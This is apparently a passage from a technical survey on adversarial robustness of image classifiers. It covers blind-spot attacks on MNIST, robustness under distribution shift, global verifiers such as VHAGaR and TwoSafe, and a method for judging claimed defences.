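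The same multiplication extends the result from each training example to a ball around it. Moving the input from x to x + v has the same effect on the first layer as changing its weights by W₁vxᵀ/‖x‖², which has size at most ‖W₁‖·‖v‖/‖x‖. If the output stays smooth while the weights move by up to 0.1, it also stays smooth while an input of norm 10 moves by up to about 0.44. Ma and Ying have to assume this smoothness under weight changes because their result for SGD covers only the final trained weights.

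They also bound the ordinary error on new inputs, provided that nearly all of these lie within a small distance δ of some training example. Their robustness theorem covers only inputs within δ of a training example, so a new input inherits protection only from a training example nearby. If the new input lies at distance d from that example and an attacker can move it by ε, the theorem covers it only if d + ε is at most δ.

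That condition is realistic only if the data vary in few independent ways. In m dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest training example takes about 2^m times as many examples, or about 1,000 times as many for m = 10 and a million times as many for m = 20. Ma and Ying point out that real data may lie close to surfaces of low dimension, but the number of examples needed still depends heavily on how low that dimension is.

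### Flatter minima and more data

Experiments on flatness in parameter space look encouraging at first sight. Stutz and colleagues measured how much the robust loss rises when each layer's weights move in a random direction by up to half their norm. By this measure, networks became less flat as soon as robust overfitting began. Across methods, flatter networks also tended to have a smaller gap in robustness between training and test images. The methods with the best robust test accuracy had an average rise in loss of 0.40 and a gap of 18 points, compared with 1.21 and 51 points for those with the worst.

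Much of this advantage disappears with early stopping. The best and worst groups had average robust test accuracies of 45.7% and 39.0% at the end of training, but 46.4% and 45.6% with early stopping. The flatter methods mostly helped by reducing overfitting late in training, which early stopping also does. The flattest network was not the most robust. Entropy-SGD, a method designed to find flat minima, had the smallest rise in loss, 0.28, but a robust test accuracy of only 41.4%.

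Adding data helped more. When Stutz and colleagues added unlabelled images to the training, robust accuracy was 56.8% on training images and 51.1% on test images. Robust accuracy on test images is a better measure of success than the gap between the two, which shrank from 52 points to 6 mostly because robust accuracy on training images fell by 32 points. On test images, robust accuracy was 5.7 points higher than for the ordinary network with early stopping.

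Rice and colleagues had a similar result when they added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. Combined with early stopping, the extra images raised robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.3% to 59.8%. Nothing else they tried clearly improved on early stopping. Artificial images have since raised robust accuracy further. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists 70.7% for the best CIFAR-10 network in its comparison, which Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues trained on images from a diffusion model. A TRADES network trained without extra images has 52.6% in the same list. The newer network is also larger, so not all of the 18-point difference comes from the data.

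### Distance from the training images

If protection depends on having training examples nearby, it should be weakest at the test images farthest from them. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to how similar two images are, so they compared the features h(x) that a network computes in one of its later layers. Their distance from a test image x to the training set is

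D(x) = (1/k) · Σ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖,

where the sum runs over the k training images whose features are closest to those of x. They used k = 5 and Euclidean distance.

They grouped the correctly classified test images by this distance and attacked them. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more often as the distance grew. This trend held whether the features came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one, and whether k was 10, 100 or 1,000. It also appeared on a dataset of German traffic signs and with a CIFAR-10 network trained for certification. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most test images were close to the training set and resisted the attack, and the successful attacks were mostly on the few distant images.

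The trend doesn't prove that distance from the training examples causes the weakness. An image whose features are unlike those of any training image is probably unusual in other ways too, such as having a strange angle or a cluttered background. The network may have a small margin at that image because it is hard to classify, whether or not training examples lie nearby.

Zhang and colleagues also compared whole datasets by estimating how much the distribution of training features differs from that of test features. With features from adversarially trained networks, the difference was 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.12 for MNIST and 0.57 for CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded on 6.4%, 9.7% and 37.9% of the correctly classified images, respectively. However, the comparison covers only three datasets, and each had a different attack radius.

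They define a blind spot as a natural-looking input, far from the training data, that the network classifies correctly but doesn't protect. They count about half of the CIFAR-10 test images as blind spots. Based on their figures, the share appears to be a third, since the network classified 87.0% of the images correctly and the attack succeeded on 37.9% of those.

### The blind-spot attack

Blind spots are easy to produce on MNIST by changing the contrast and brightness of every pixel:

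x′ = αx + β.

Pixels run from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, for example, white stays white and the black background becomes a very dark grey. People and the network still classify the changed image x′ correctly, so it isn't an adversarial example. The attack then starts from x′.

The table shows results for the MNIST network adversarially trained at radius 0.3. Lowering the contrast shrinks all differences within the image, so Zhang and colleagues also report attack success under the stricter limit 0.3α.

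| α, β | Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, limit 0.3α | 0.33 minus the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (original) | 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 0.33 |
| 0.9, 0 | 0.05 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% | 0.28 |
| 0.9, 0.05 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 82.5% | 0.23 |
| 0.8, 0 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 94.9% | 52.3% | 0.23 |
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.20 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% | 0.13 |
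| 0.7, 0 | 0.15 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.5% | 0.18 |
| 0.7, 0.15 | 0.30 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% | 0.03 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while attack success rose from 9.7% to nearly 100%. On Fashion-MNIST, with a training radius of 0.1, setting α to 0.9 and β to 0.05 raised attack success from 6.4% to 62.6% and left accuracy at 86%.

Every changed image is within 0.3 of its original, so a network that is robust up to 0.3 around the original must classify the changed image correctly, which explains the steady accuracy. Robustness around the changed image is guaranteed only up to 0.3 minus the largest change to a pixel. In every row with a changed image, both attack limits exceed that radius, so the attacks can go beyond the guarantee. This explanation is simpler and fits the table better than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed images have moved away from the training data. When they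 measured D(x′) for such images, it had barely changed, too little to detect the attack reliably.

The results in the table look as if the protection around most originals ended at a distance of about 0.33, a number chosen here to fit the results. The last column gives how much of that distance would remain around the changed image, and an attack should succeed when its limit exceeds this remainder. At a change of 0.05, this predicts success with a limit of 0.3 and failure with 0.27, and the measured success rates are 75.2% and 15.2%. It also predicts failure on the originals and success in all other cases. The least clear case is the success rate of 52.3%, where the limit of 0.24 barely exceeds the remaining 0.23.

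A network that treated every pixel darker than 0.33 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as black would behave much like this. Brightening a black background by 0.3 would not affect it, but if the background started at 0.1, brightening it by 0.24 would.

The MNIST experiment largely measures how far protection extends from the original images, but it also bears on new inputs. If the network had learned a general tolerance for changes of 0.3, the changed digits would have tolerated further changes of 0.3. Instead, their tolerance was roughly what remained of the original images' tolerance after the first change.

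### Defences certified on training data

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on two defences that train for provable robustness. The first, by Wong and Kolter, raises a certified bound at the training examples. On their MNIST network, with radius 0.1, changing the images with α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 raised attack success from 2.2% to 86.4%, or to 80.7% under the stricter limit of 0.09. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.4%. The second, by Sinha and colleagues, uses a Euclidean radius of 2. The same change to the images raised attack success from 12.2% to 58.9%, or to 45.6% under the stricter limit.

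The largest change to a pixel here is 0.1, which equals Wong and Kolter's radius and so leaves no guaranteed protection around an image changed that much. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.025, the largest change is 0.05, so a changed image is guaranteed protection only within a radius of 0.05. But the attack, with a limit of 0.095, succeeded on only 17.6% of these images, so protection extended somewhat farther than the geometry guarantees.

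Zhang and colleagues write that such methods cannot practically guarantee robustness on test data. No one can guarantee in advance that every test image will be certified. But a system with online certification would abstain on any changed digit that has an adversarial example within the radius, so the blind-spot attack would make it withhold answers rather than give wrong ones.

### Robustness on shifted data

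Changes in contrast and brightness also happen without an attacker, as do fog, blur and new cameras. Li and colleagues measured how such shifts affect 706 robust networks. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used fifteen artificial corruptions, each at five strengths, and four alternative collections of images with the same classes. They attacked the images in every set at the usual radius, so a network had to classify images under both the shift and the attack.

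Under distribution shifts, robust accuracy against attacks that cap the change to any pixel fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 points on ImageNet. Some shifts caused much larger drops. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 30 points under fog and 32 under altered contrast.

Part of the fall is ordinary error, because networks also misclassify more unaltered images after a shift. The shifts lowered the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy without an attack from 93.2% to 76.0%, and its robust accuracy from 70.7% to 44.4%. The share of correctly classified images that also withstood the attack therefore fell from 76% to 58%. So protection carries over less well than accuracy does, as Zhang and colleagues found in 2019, though the drop is far smaller than in their MNIST experiment.

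Their forecast that adversarial training couldn't scale to complex images looks too pessimistic. They argued that no practical number of training images would cover all the blind spots. By their figures, the CIFAR-10 network they tested had a robust accuracy of about 54%, well below the 70.7% that Li and colleagues list for a newer network (with a different attack). But after a shift, the newer network is roughly as robust as the weakest network in the published table was on ordinary test images (43.3%). The comparison also doesn't measure distances to the training images, so it can't show whether distance explains the losses.

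Li and colleagues say that gains in robust accuracy on the standard test set bring diminishing returns under shift, because the most robust networks lose the most points. On average over the image shifts and six unfamiliar types of attack, the best network's robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 40.1%, and that of the weakest network in the table fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. But both networks kept about the same proportion of their robust accuracy, about 57%.

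For many shifts, robust accuracy on shifted images rises linearly with robust accuracy on the standard test set. Extra data, larger networks and most other improvements raise both, but seldom raise accuracy on shifted images more than this line predicts. Li and colleagues extend the line to estimate that existing methods cannot exceed 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet images. But they found several variants of adversarial training that might do better than the line predicts.

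Individual networks can lose much more robustness than the average. Gaussian noise lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9 points on average, but a network that ranked 22nd on the standard test set, trained with a method called HAT, lost 46 of its 61 points.

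## How to measure whether robustness is only local

The weakness of the network trained with HAT appeared only in a second measurement, on noisy images. A robust accuracy figure describes one set of inputs, one radius and one attack. Testing whether a defence is only local, in either sense, requires varying the inputs and the radius separately and knowing in which direction each measurement can be wrong.

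### What each measurement covers

| Measurement | Inputs covered | Type of result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under attack | Test inputs | Upper bound on the share that is robust | Tens to thousands of network passes per input |
| Local verification | Test inputs, one at a time | Exact, or a lower bound if the method approximates | Exponential in the worst case for exact methods |
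| Sampling with a statistical guarantee (gRoMA) | A chosen region | Estimate with a stated margin of error | One local check per sample |
| Score from generated samples (GREAT Score) | Whatever the generator produces | Estimated average of a lower bound on the safe distance | About one pass per image |
| Lipschitz estimate from sampled slopes | A ball around one input | Tends to overstate the safe distance | Many gradients per input |
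| Lipschitz bound from the weights | All inputs | Lower bound on the safe distance | One calculation per network |
| Exact global verification | All inputs in a stated box | Lower and upper bounds that close in on the true value | Seconds to hours, for small networks only |

Robust accuracy under attack is the most common measurement because it works on networks of any size. AutoAttack is more reliable than PGD alone, since one of its attacks uses no gradients, but failing to find an adversarial example still doesn't prove that none exists. With 1,000 test images, the measurement also has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way.

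A local verifier tries to prove that the class stays the same throughout the ball around one input. It can return a proof, a counterexample or no decision, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) explains. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) contrasts exact solvers with faster methods that analyse a looser approximation of the network. The faster methods never certify an unsafe input, but they can fail to certify a safe one. If such a method certifies 60% of test inputs for one network and 50% for another, the second network may be no less robust, only harder to analyse. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen therefore prefer exact verification for comparing networks.

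Even a Lipschitz bound computed from the weights can be too small if the software only estimates it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, point out that certifiers for globally robust networks often use power iteration, which doesn't guarantee a sound result. Power iteration estimates a layer's spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose, then measuring how much the layer stretches the vector. The layer can't stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too small. Suppose a layer doubles the first input number and leaves the second alone, so its norm is 2. Starting from the vector (0.1, 0.995), the estimate is 1.01 at first, 1.19 after one round and 1.78 after two. Stopping after one round would make the certified distances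 68% too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier whose code comes with a machine-checked proof of soundness.

### Sampling beyond the test set

Robustness can also be measured on a sample other than the test set. gRoMA, by Levy and colleagues, samples from a chosen region of input space. According to Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, gRoMA estimates the probability that inputs within ε of each other have outputs within δ of each other. Its margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

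Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that Levy and colleagues used 100 samples in their evaluation. For a simple pass rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 14 percentage points at 95% confidence with 100 samples, and half a point with 70,000. Even if all 100 samples pass, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. These bounds also apply only to the distribution the samples came from, so a high pass rate on random noise is no evidence of robustness on photographs.

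GREAT Score uses a generative model to produce new images resembling the training data. It uses the classifier's scores to compute a safe distance for each image, then averages the distances. This covers more images than a fixed test set, but the images are only as realistic as the generator can make them. The average also doesn't show how the distances vary, since it can be the same whether every image has a moderate safe distance or some have a large one and others almost none.

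### Limiting the change in output

Global verification covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that don't resemble the data. Reluplex, a verifier published by Katz and colleagues in 2017, was an early tool for global verification. Its global property requires that the outputs for any two inputs within ε of each other differ by at most δ, as does the property that Fukuda and colleagues use.

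A classifier can satisfy this property and still change its predicted class. Suppose δ is 0.1 and a small alteration to the input changes the scores of two classes from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.47 and 0.53. Each score has moved by only 0.05, so the property holds, but the predicted class is different. A classifier can also violate the property without changing its predicted class, for example if the scores go from 30 and 0 to 20 and 5.

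If perturbations of size up to ε can change the margin by at most δ, every input with a margin above δ keeps its class, so a limit on output change does give some protection. In the toy classifier with score tanh(ax), the largest change at ε = 0.3 is between the inputs −0.15 and 0.15. It is 0.30 for a = 1 and 1.27 for a = 5. Inputs scoring above 0.30 are therefore safe when a = 1, but the limit protects no inputs when a = 5, because no score can exceed 1.

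### The most confident input that an attack can flip

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define robustness directly in terms of the predicted class. Their definition allows inputs with small margins to change class, since some always will. For a class c and a set of allowed alterations, they seek the smallest threshold for which every input assigned to c with at least that margin keeps its class under every allowed alteration. Their verifier, VHAGaR, computes lower and upper bounds on this threshold.

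The definition places a condition on infinitely many inputs, which standard optimisation solvers can't handle. VHAGaR instead searches for the pair of inputs, x and x′, with the largest margin at x, where x belongs to class c and x′ is an allowed alteration of x that doesn't belong to c. This margin is the threshold, apart from rounding.

The search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take any value in a range and others only whole values, here 0 or 1. It contains two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′, with constraints that keep each pixel of x′ within ε of the same pixel in x. Each ReLU has a switch, s, which is 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input v lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output z must satisfy

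z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u·s, z ≤ v − l(1 − s).

These conditions force z to equal v when s = 1 and 0 when s = 0. The program therefore represents the network exactly, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of switches, which the second copy doubles. With 100 ReLUs, one copy allows about 10^30 combinations of switch settings, and two copies allow about 10^60.

VHAGaR reduces the work in two ways. First, it looks for relationships between the two copies. For example, if the alteration blackens a single pixel, any unit that receives nothing from that pixel has the same value in both copies, so one switch is enough for both. Second, it runs an attack that changes both the original inputs and the alterations. The attack starts from up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins and uses PGD to raise the margin at x while keeping x′ in the wrong class. Any successful pair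 gives the solver a lower bound on the threshold, so it can ignore every pair with a smaller margin.

In tests on two MNIST networks, VHAGaR was on average 78.6 times faster than the plain program, but only 1.7 times faster than the program with the relationships and no attack, so most of the gain came from the relationships. The user can stop the solver at any time and still get valid bounds. The lower bound comes from a pair the solver has found, and the upper bound comes from a proof that no pair has a margin above it.

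### The threshold in the toy classifier

In the toy classifier, an input must reach 0 before its class can change. At ε = 0.3, the most confident positive input that an attacker can flip is therefore x = 0.3, and the threshold is tanh(0.3a).

| | a = 1 | a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the training input x = 1 | 0.42 | 0.0009 |
| Score at the training input | 0.76 | 0.9999 |
| Threshold at ε = 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
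| Share of evenly spread inputs above the threshold | 70% | 70% |

Raising a makes the classifier much flatter at its training inputs, but the score needed for safety rises from 0.29 to 0.91. An attacker can now flip inputs on which the classifier seems very confident. The safe inputs are still the 70% of evenly spread inputs that lie more than 0.3 from the boundary.

The share of realistic inputs above the threshold is more informative than the threshold itself, because a change in the scale or shape of the scores can raise the threshold without making the network less robust.

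### What VHAGaR found

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with between 20 and 2,077 neurons and gave the solver three hours for each pair of an original class and a wrong class. The table shows their results when the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε. The percentages are averages over the class pairs, relative to the largest margin any input can produce for the class. The last column gives the largest margin among images in the dataset, on the same scale.

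| Network | Neurons | ε | Bounds on the threshold | Minutes | Largest dataset margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 3.9 | 73% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 0.4 | 73% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 | 30% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59% | 166 | 30% |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 4.9 | 42% |
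| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 178 | 46% |

A network's size alone doesn't determine the solver's running time. At ε = 0.05, the solver found the threshold for the network with 2,077 neurons in about five minutes, but it ran out of time on the smaller convolutional network.

Judging by these averages, the upper bound is below the largest dataset margin in only two of the six rows. In the other four, the proof covers no images in the dataset. Those images may still be safe, because a single pair anywhere in input space sets the threshold, and that pair may look like random noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would restrict the search to meaningful inputs if they could, but nobody has formally described what makes an image meaningful.

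They also searched for alterations around 70,000 dataset images. For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the largest confidence margin among the images they could flip was 42%, while the threshold over all inputs was at least 80%. The search was approximate, so the true figure for dataset images may be higher. Still, the gap suggests that the network is more fragile away from the data than near it, which testing only dataset images could not have shown.

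On average, VHAGaR's lower bounds were 25.6 times those from sampling random inputs and 9.2 times those from sampling dataset images. The gap for random inputs is partly because that method reported an average over its samples, while VHAGaR searches for the maximum. Both kinds of sampling were more than a hundred times faster than VHAGaR.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can compute the same threshold by testing one value after another. In the main results, every upper bound it reached was above 100% of the largest possible margin, so it did not prove any input safe. The average gap between its upper and lower bounds was 154.7, compared with 1.9 for VHAGaR.

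The threshold also depends heavily on the kind of alteration. For the network with 2,077 neurons, it was 25% when every pixel could change by 0.05, but 99% when the image could shift by one to three pixels in each direction. An attacker using shifts can therefore change the classification of some inputs even when the network's confidence is close to its maximum.

### Newer global verifiers

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, measure confidence by the predicted probability instead of the margin. Their verifier, TwoSafe, can check two properties for a confidence level τ:

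- One-sided: if the network assigns a class with probability above τ, every input within ε gets the same class. This is close to VHAGaR's property.
- Two-sided: if two inputs are within ε of each other and both get probabilities above τ, they get the same class.

The two-sided property is global robustness with refusal if the system refuses to answer whenever the probability is τ or less. Suppose the network labels a photograph "dog" with probability 0.95 and a slightly altered copy "cat" with probability 0.6. At τ = 0.8, this violates the one-sided property but not the two-sided one, because the system would refuse to answer on the altered copy. In the toy classifier at ε = 0.3, the two-sided property requires a score above only 0.15 for a = 1 and 0.64 for a = 5, because two inputs within 0.3 of each other on opposite sides of the boundary can't both be more than 0.15 from it.

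TwoSafe follows pairs of inputs through the network together. For one input number between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes the pair as

x = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05q and y = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05r,

where p, q and r can each take any value from −1 to 1. The shared variable p moves both inputs across the range, while q and r separate them by at most 0.1. These formulas describe exactly the pairs that the property is about. TwoSafe then computes bounds on both outputs and on their difference, layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it divides the range of one variable in half and tries again. Dividing the inputs themselves could miss a pair with one member on each side of the division.

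The table gives the lowest confidence level at which TwoSafe proved each property within two hours. The lowest level tested was 0.6.

| Task | ReLUs | ε | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 seconds) | 0.8 (58 seconds) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 seconds) | 0.6 (6,914 seconds) |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 seconds) | 0.6 (11 seconds) |
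| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 seconds) | 0.9 (11 seconds) |

For activity recognition at ε = 0.01, TwoSafe also found a real violation of the two-sided property at τ = 0.6.

These radii are very small. In the activity data, 0.001 is 0.05% of each input's range, while VHAGaR's 0.05 is 5% of a pixel's range. "Global" also means everywhere in a chosen box, and the box for collision avoidance covers less than a tenth of the range of three of the five inputs. VHAGaR handled 2,077 neurons two years before Athavale and colleagues wrote that global verifiers are limited to tens of neurons.

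Verifiers that bound the change in output can handle larger networks. Wang and colleagues ran GROCET on networks with 1,400 to more than 10,000 hidden neurons, though its bounds can be far above any change that an attack finds. The bounds are loose partly because GROCET bounds each ReLU with straight lines, which allow the ReLU's output to change even when its input stays the same. GROCET can remove this error for a chosen ReLU by splitting the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input rises and one where it falls.

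SABRE, the 2026 verifier by Fukuda and colleagues, makes the same kind of split and adds a rule that chooses the next ReLU to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bound. On 817 verification problems, SABRE solved more of them, and faster, than methods that split on the ReLUs of each copy separately. It is still approximate, so a failure to prove the property doesn't show that the network violates it.

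All these networks are small by the standards of image classification. The ResNet-18 usually trained on CIFAR-10 applies more than half a million ReLUs to each image.

### Judging a claimed defence

A large network's robustness has to be judged mainly by attacks, so the attacks need checking first. An evaluator should run a gradient-free attack alongside PGD on the same images. If it finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients may be masked, and PGD's result is not evidence of a short radius or poor coverage. The evaluator should then record, for each image, the smallest change that succeeded in any attack. As a further check on the attacks, robust accuracy should reach zero at a large enough radius.

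Four comparisons can then help separate the two meanings of "only local".

| Comparison | Short radius | Poor coverage of inputs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy against radius, beyond the training ε | Most images hold up to about ε, then fail together | Many images fail at tiny radii, while others hold well beyond ε | Most images hold until the correct label becomes doubtful |
| Robust accuracy against distance from the training data | All groups fail at similar radii, just beyond ε | Distant groups fail even at small radii | All groups hold well beyond ε |
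| Both plots on shifted inputs | Protection shrinks by about the size of the shift | Many shifted inputs have almost no protection, even after small shifts | Robust and ordinary accuracy fall in proportion |
| Local Lipschitz estimates near and away from the data | Slopes rise sharply just outside ε, and the class soon changes | Slopes are steep relative to the margin at new inputs but not at training inputs | Slopes are steep only where inputs don't occur |

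The plot of robust accuracy against radius is the most useful because it shows how the distance needed to change the prediction varies between images. Suppose that distance is 10/255 for every image in one network, while in another it is 2/255 for half the images and 20/255 for the rest. The averages are almost the same, at 10/255 and 11/255. But at a radius of 8/255, the first network has 100% robust accuracy and the second has 50%, and at 12/255 the first has 0% and the second still has 50%. The first network is robust on every image but only within a short radius, whereas the second is robust to larger changes but only on half the images. A test at a single radius would show only which network did better at that radius.

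To plot robustness against distance, the evaluator can sort correctly classified test images by feature distance from the training images, as Zhang and colleagues did. Ten groups of 1,000 images keep the sampling error in each group near 3 percentage points. Because distant images may also be harder to classify, the evaluator should compare images with similar margins. It also helps to repeat the plot with attacks at half the training radius. If distant images resist those attacks, they have some protection, but over a smaller radius.

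The evaluator should divide robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy on shifted inputs, because a network that misclassifies more images will have lower robust accuracy even if the images it classifies correctly are as well protected as before. The size of the shift also matters, because a shifted input may already be partway to the edge of the protected region, as in the blind-spot experiments on MNIST.

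The Lipschitz comparison is the easiest measure to misread. In the toy classifier, the slope at the boundary is 2.4 times the slope at the training inputs when a = 1 and about 5,500 times when a = 5, but both versions protect exactly the same inputs. A large ratio is worrying only if the steep region lies close to inputs the classifier will receive.

If the network has no more than a few thousand ReLUs, the evaluator can also try to compute VHAGaR's threshold at the training radius and count the test inputs whose margins exceed the upper bound. If nearly all of them do, the network is robust at that radius on those inputs and on any others it classifies as confidently, anywhere in input space. If few do, the result is inconclusive, because the pair of inputs that sets the threshold may be unlike anything the network will receive in use.
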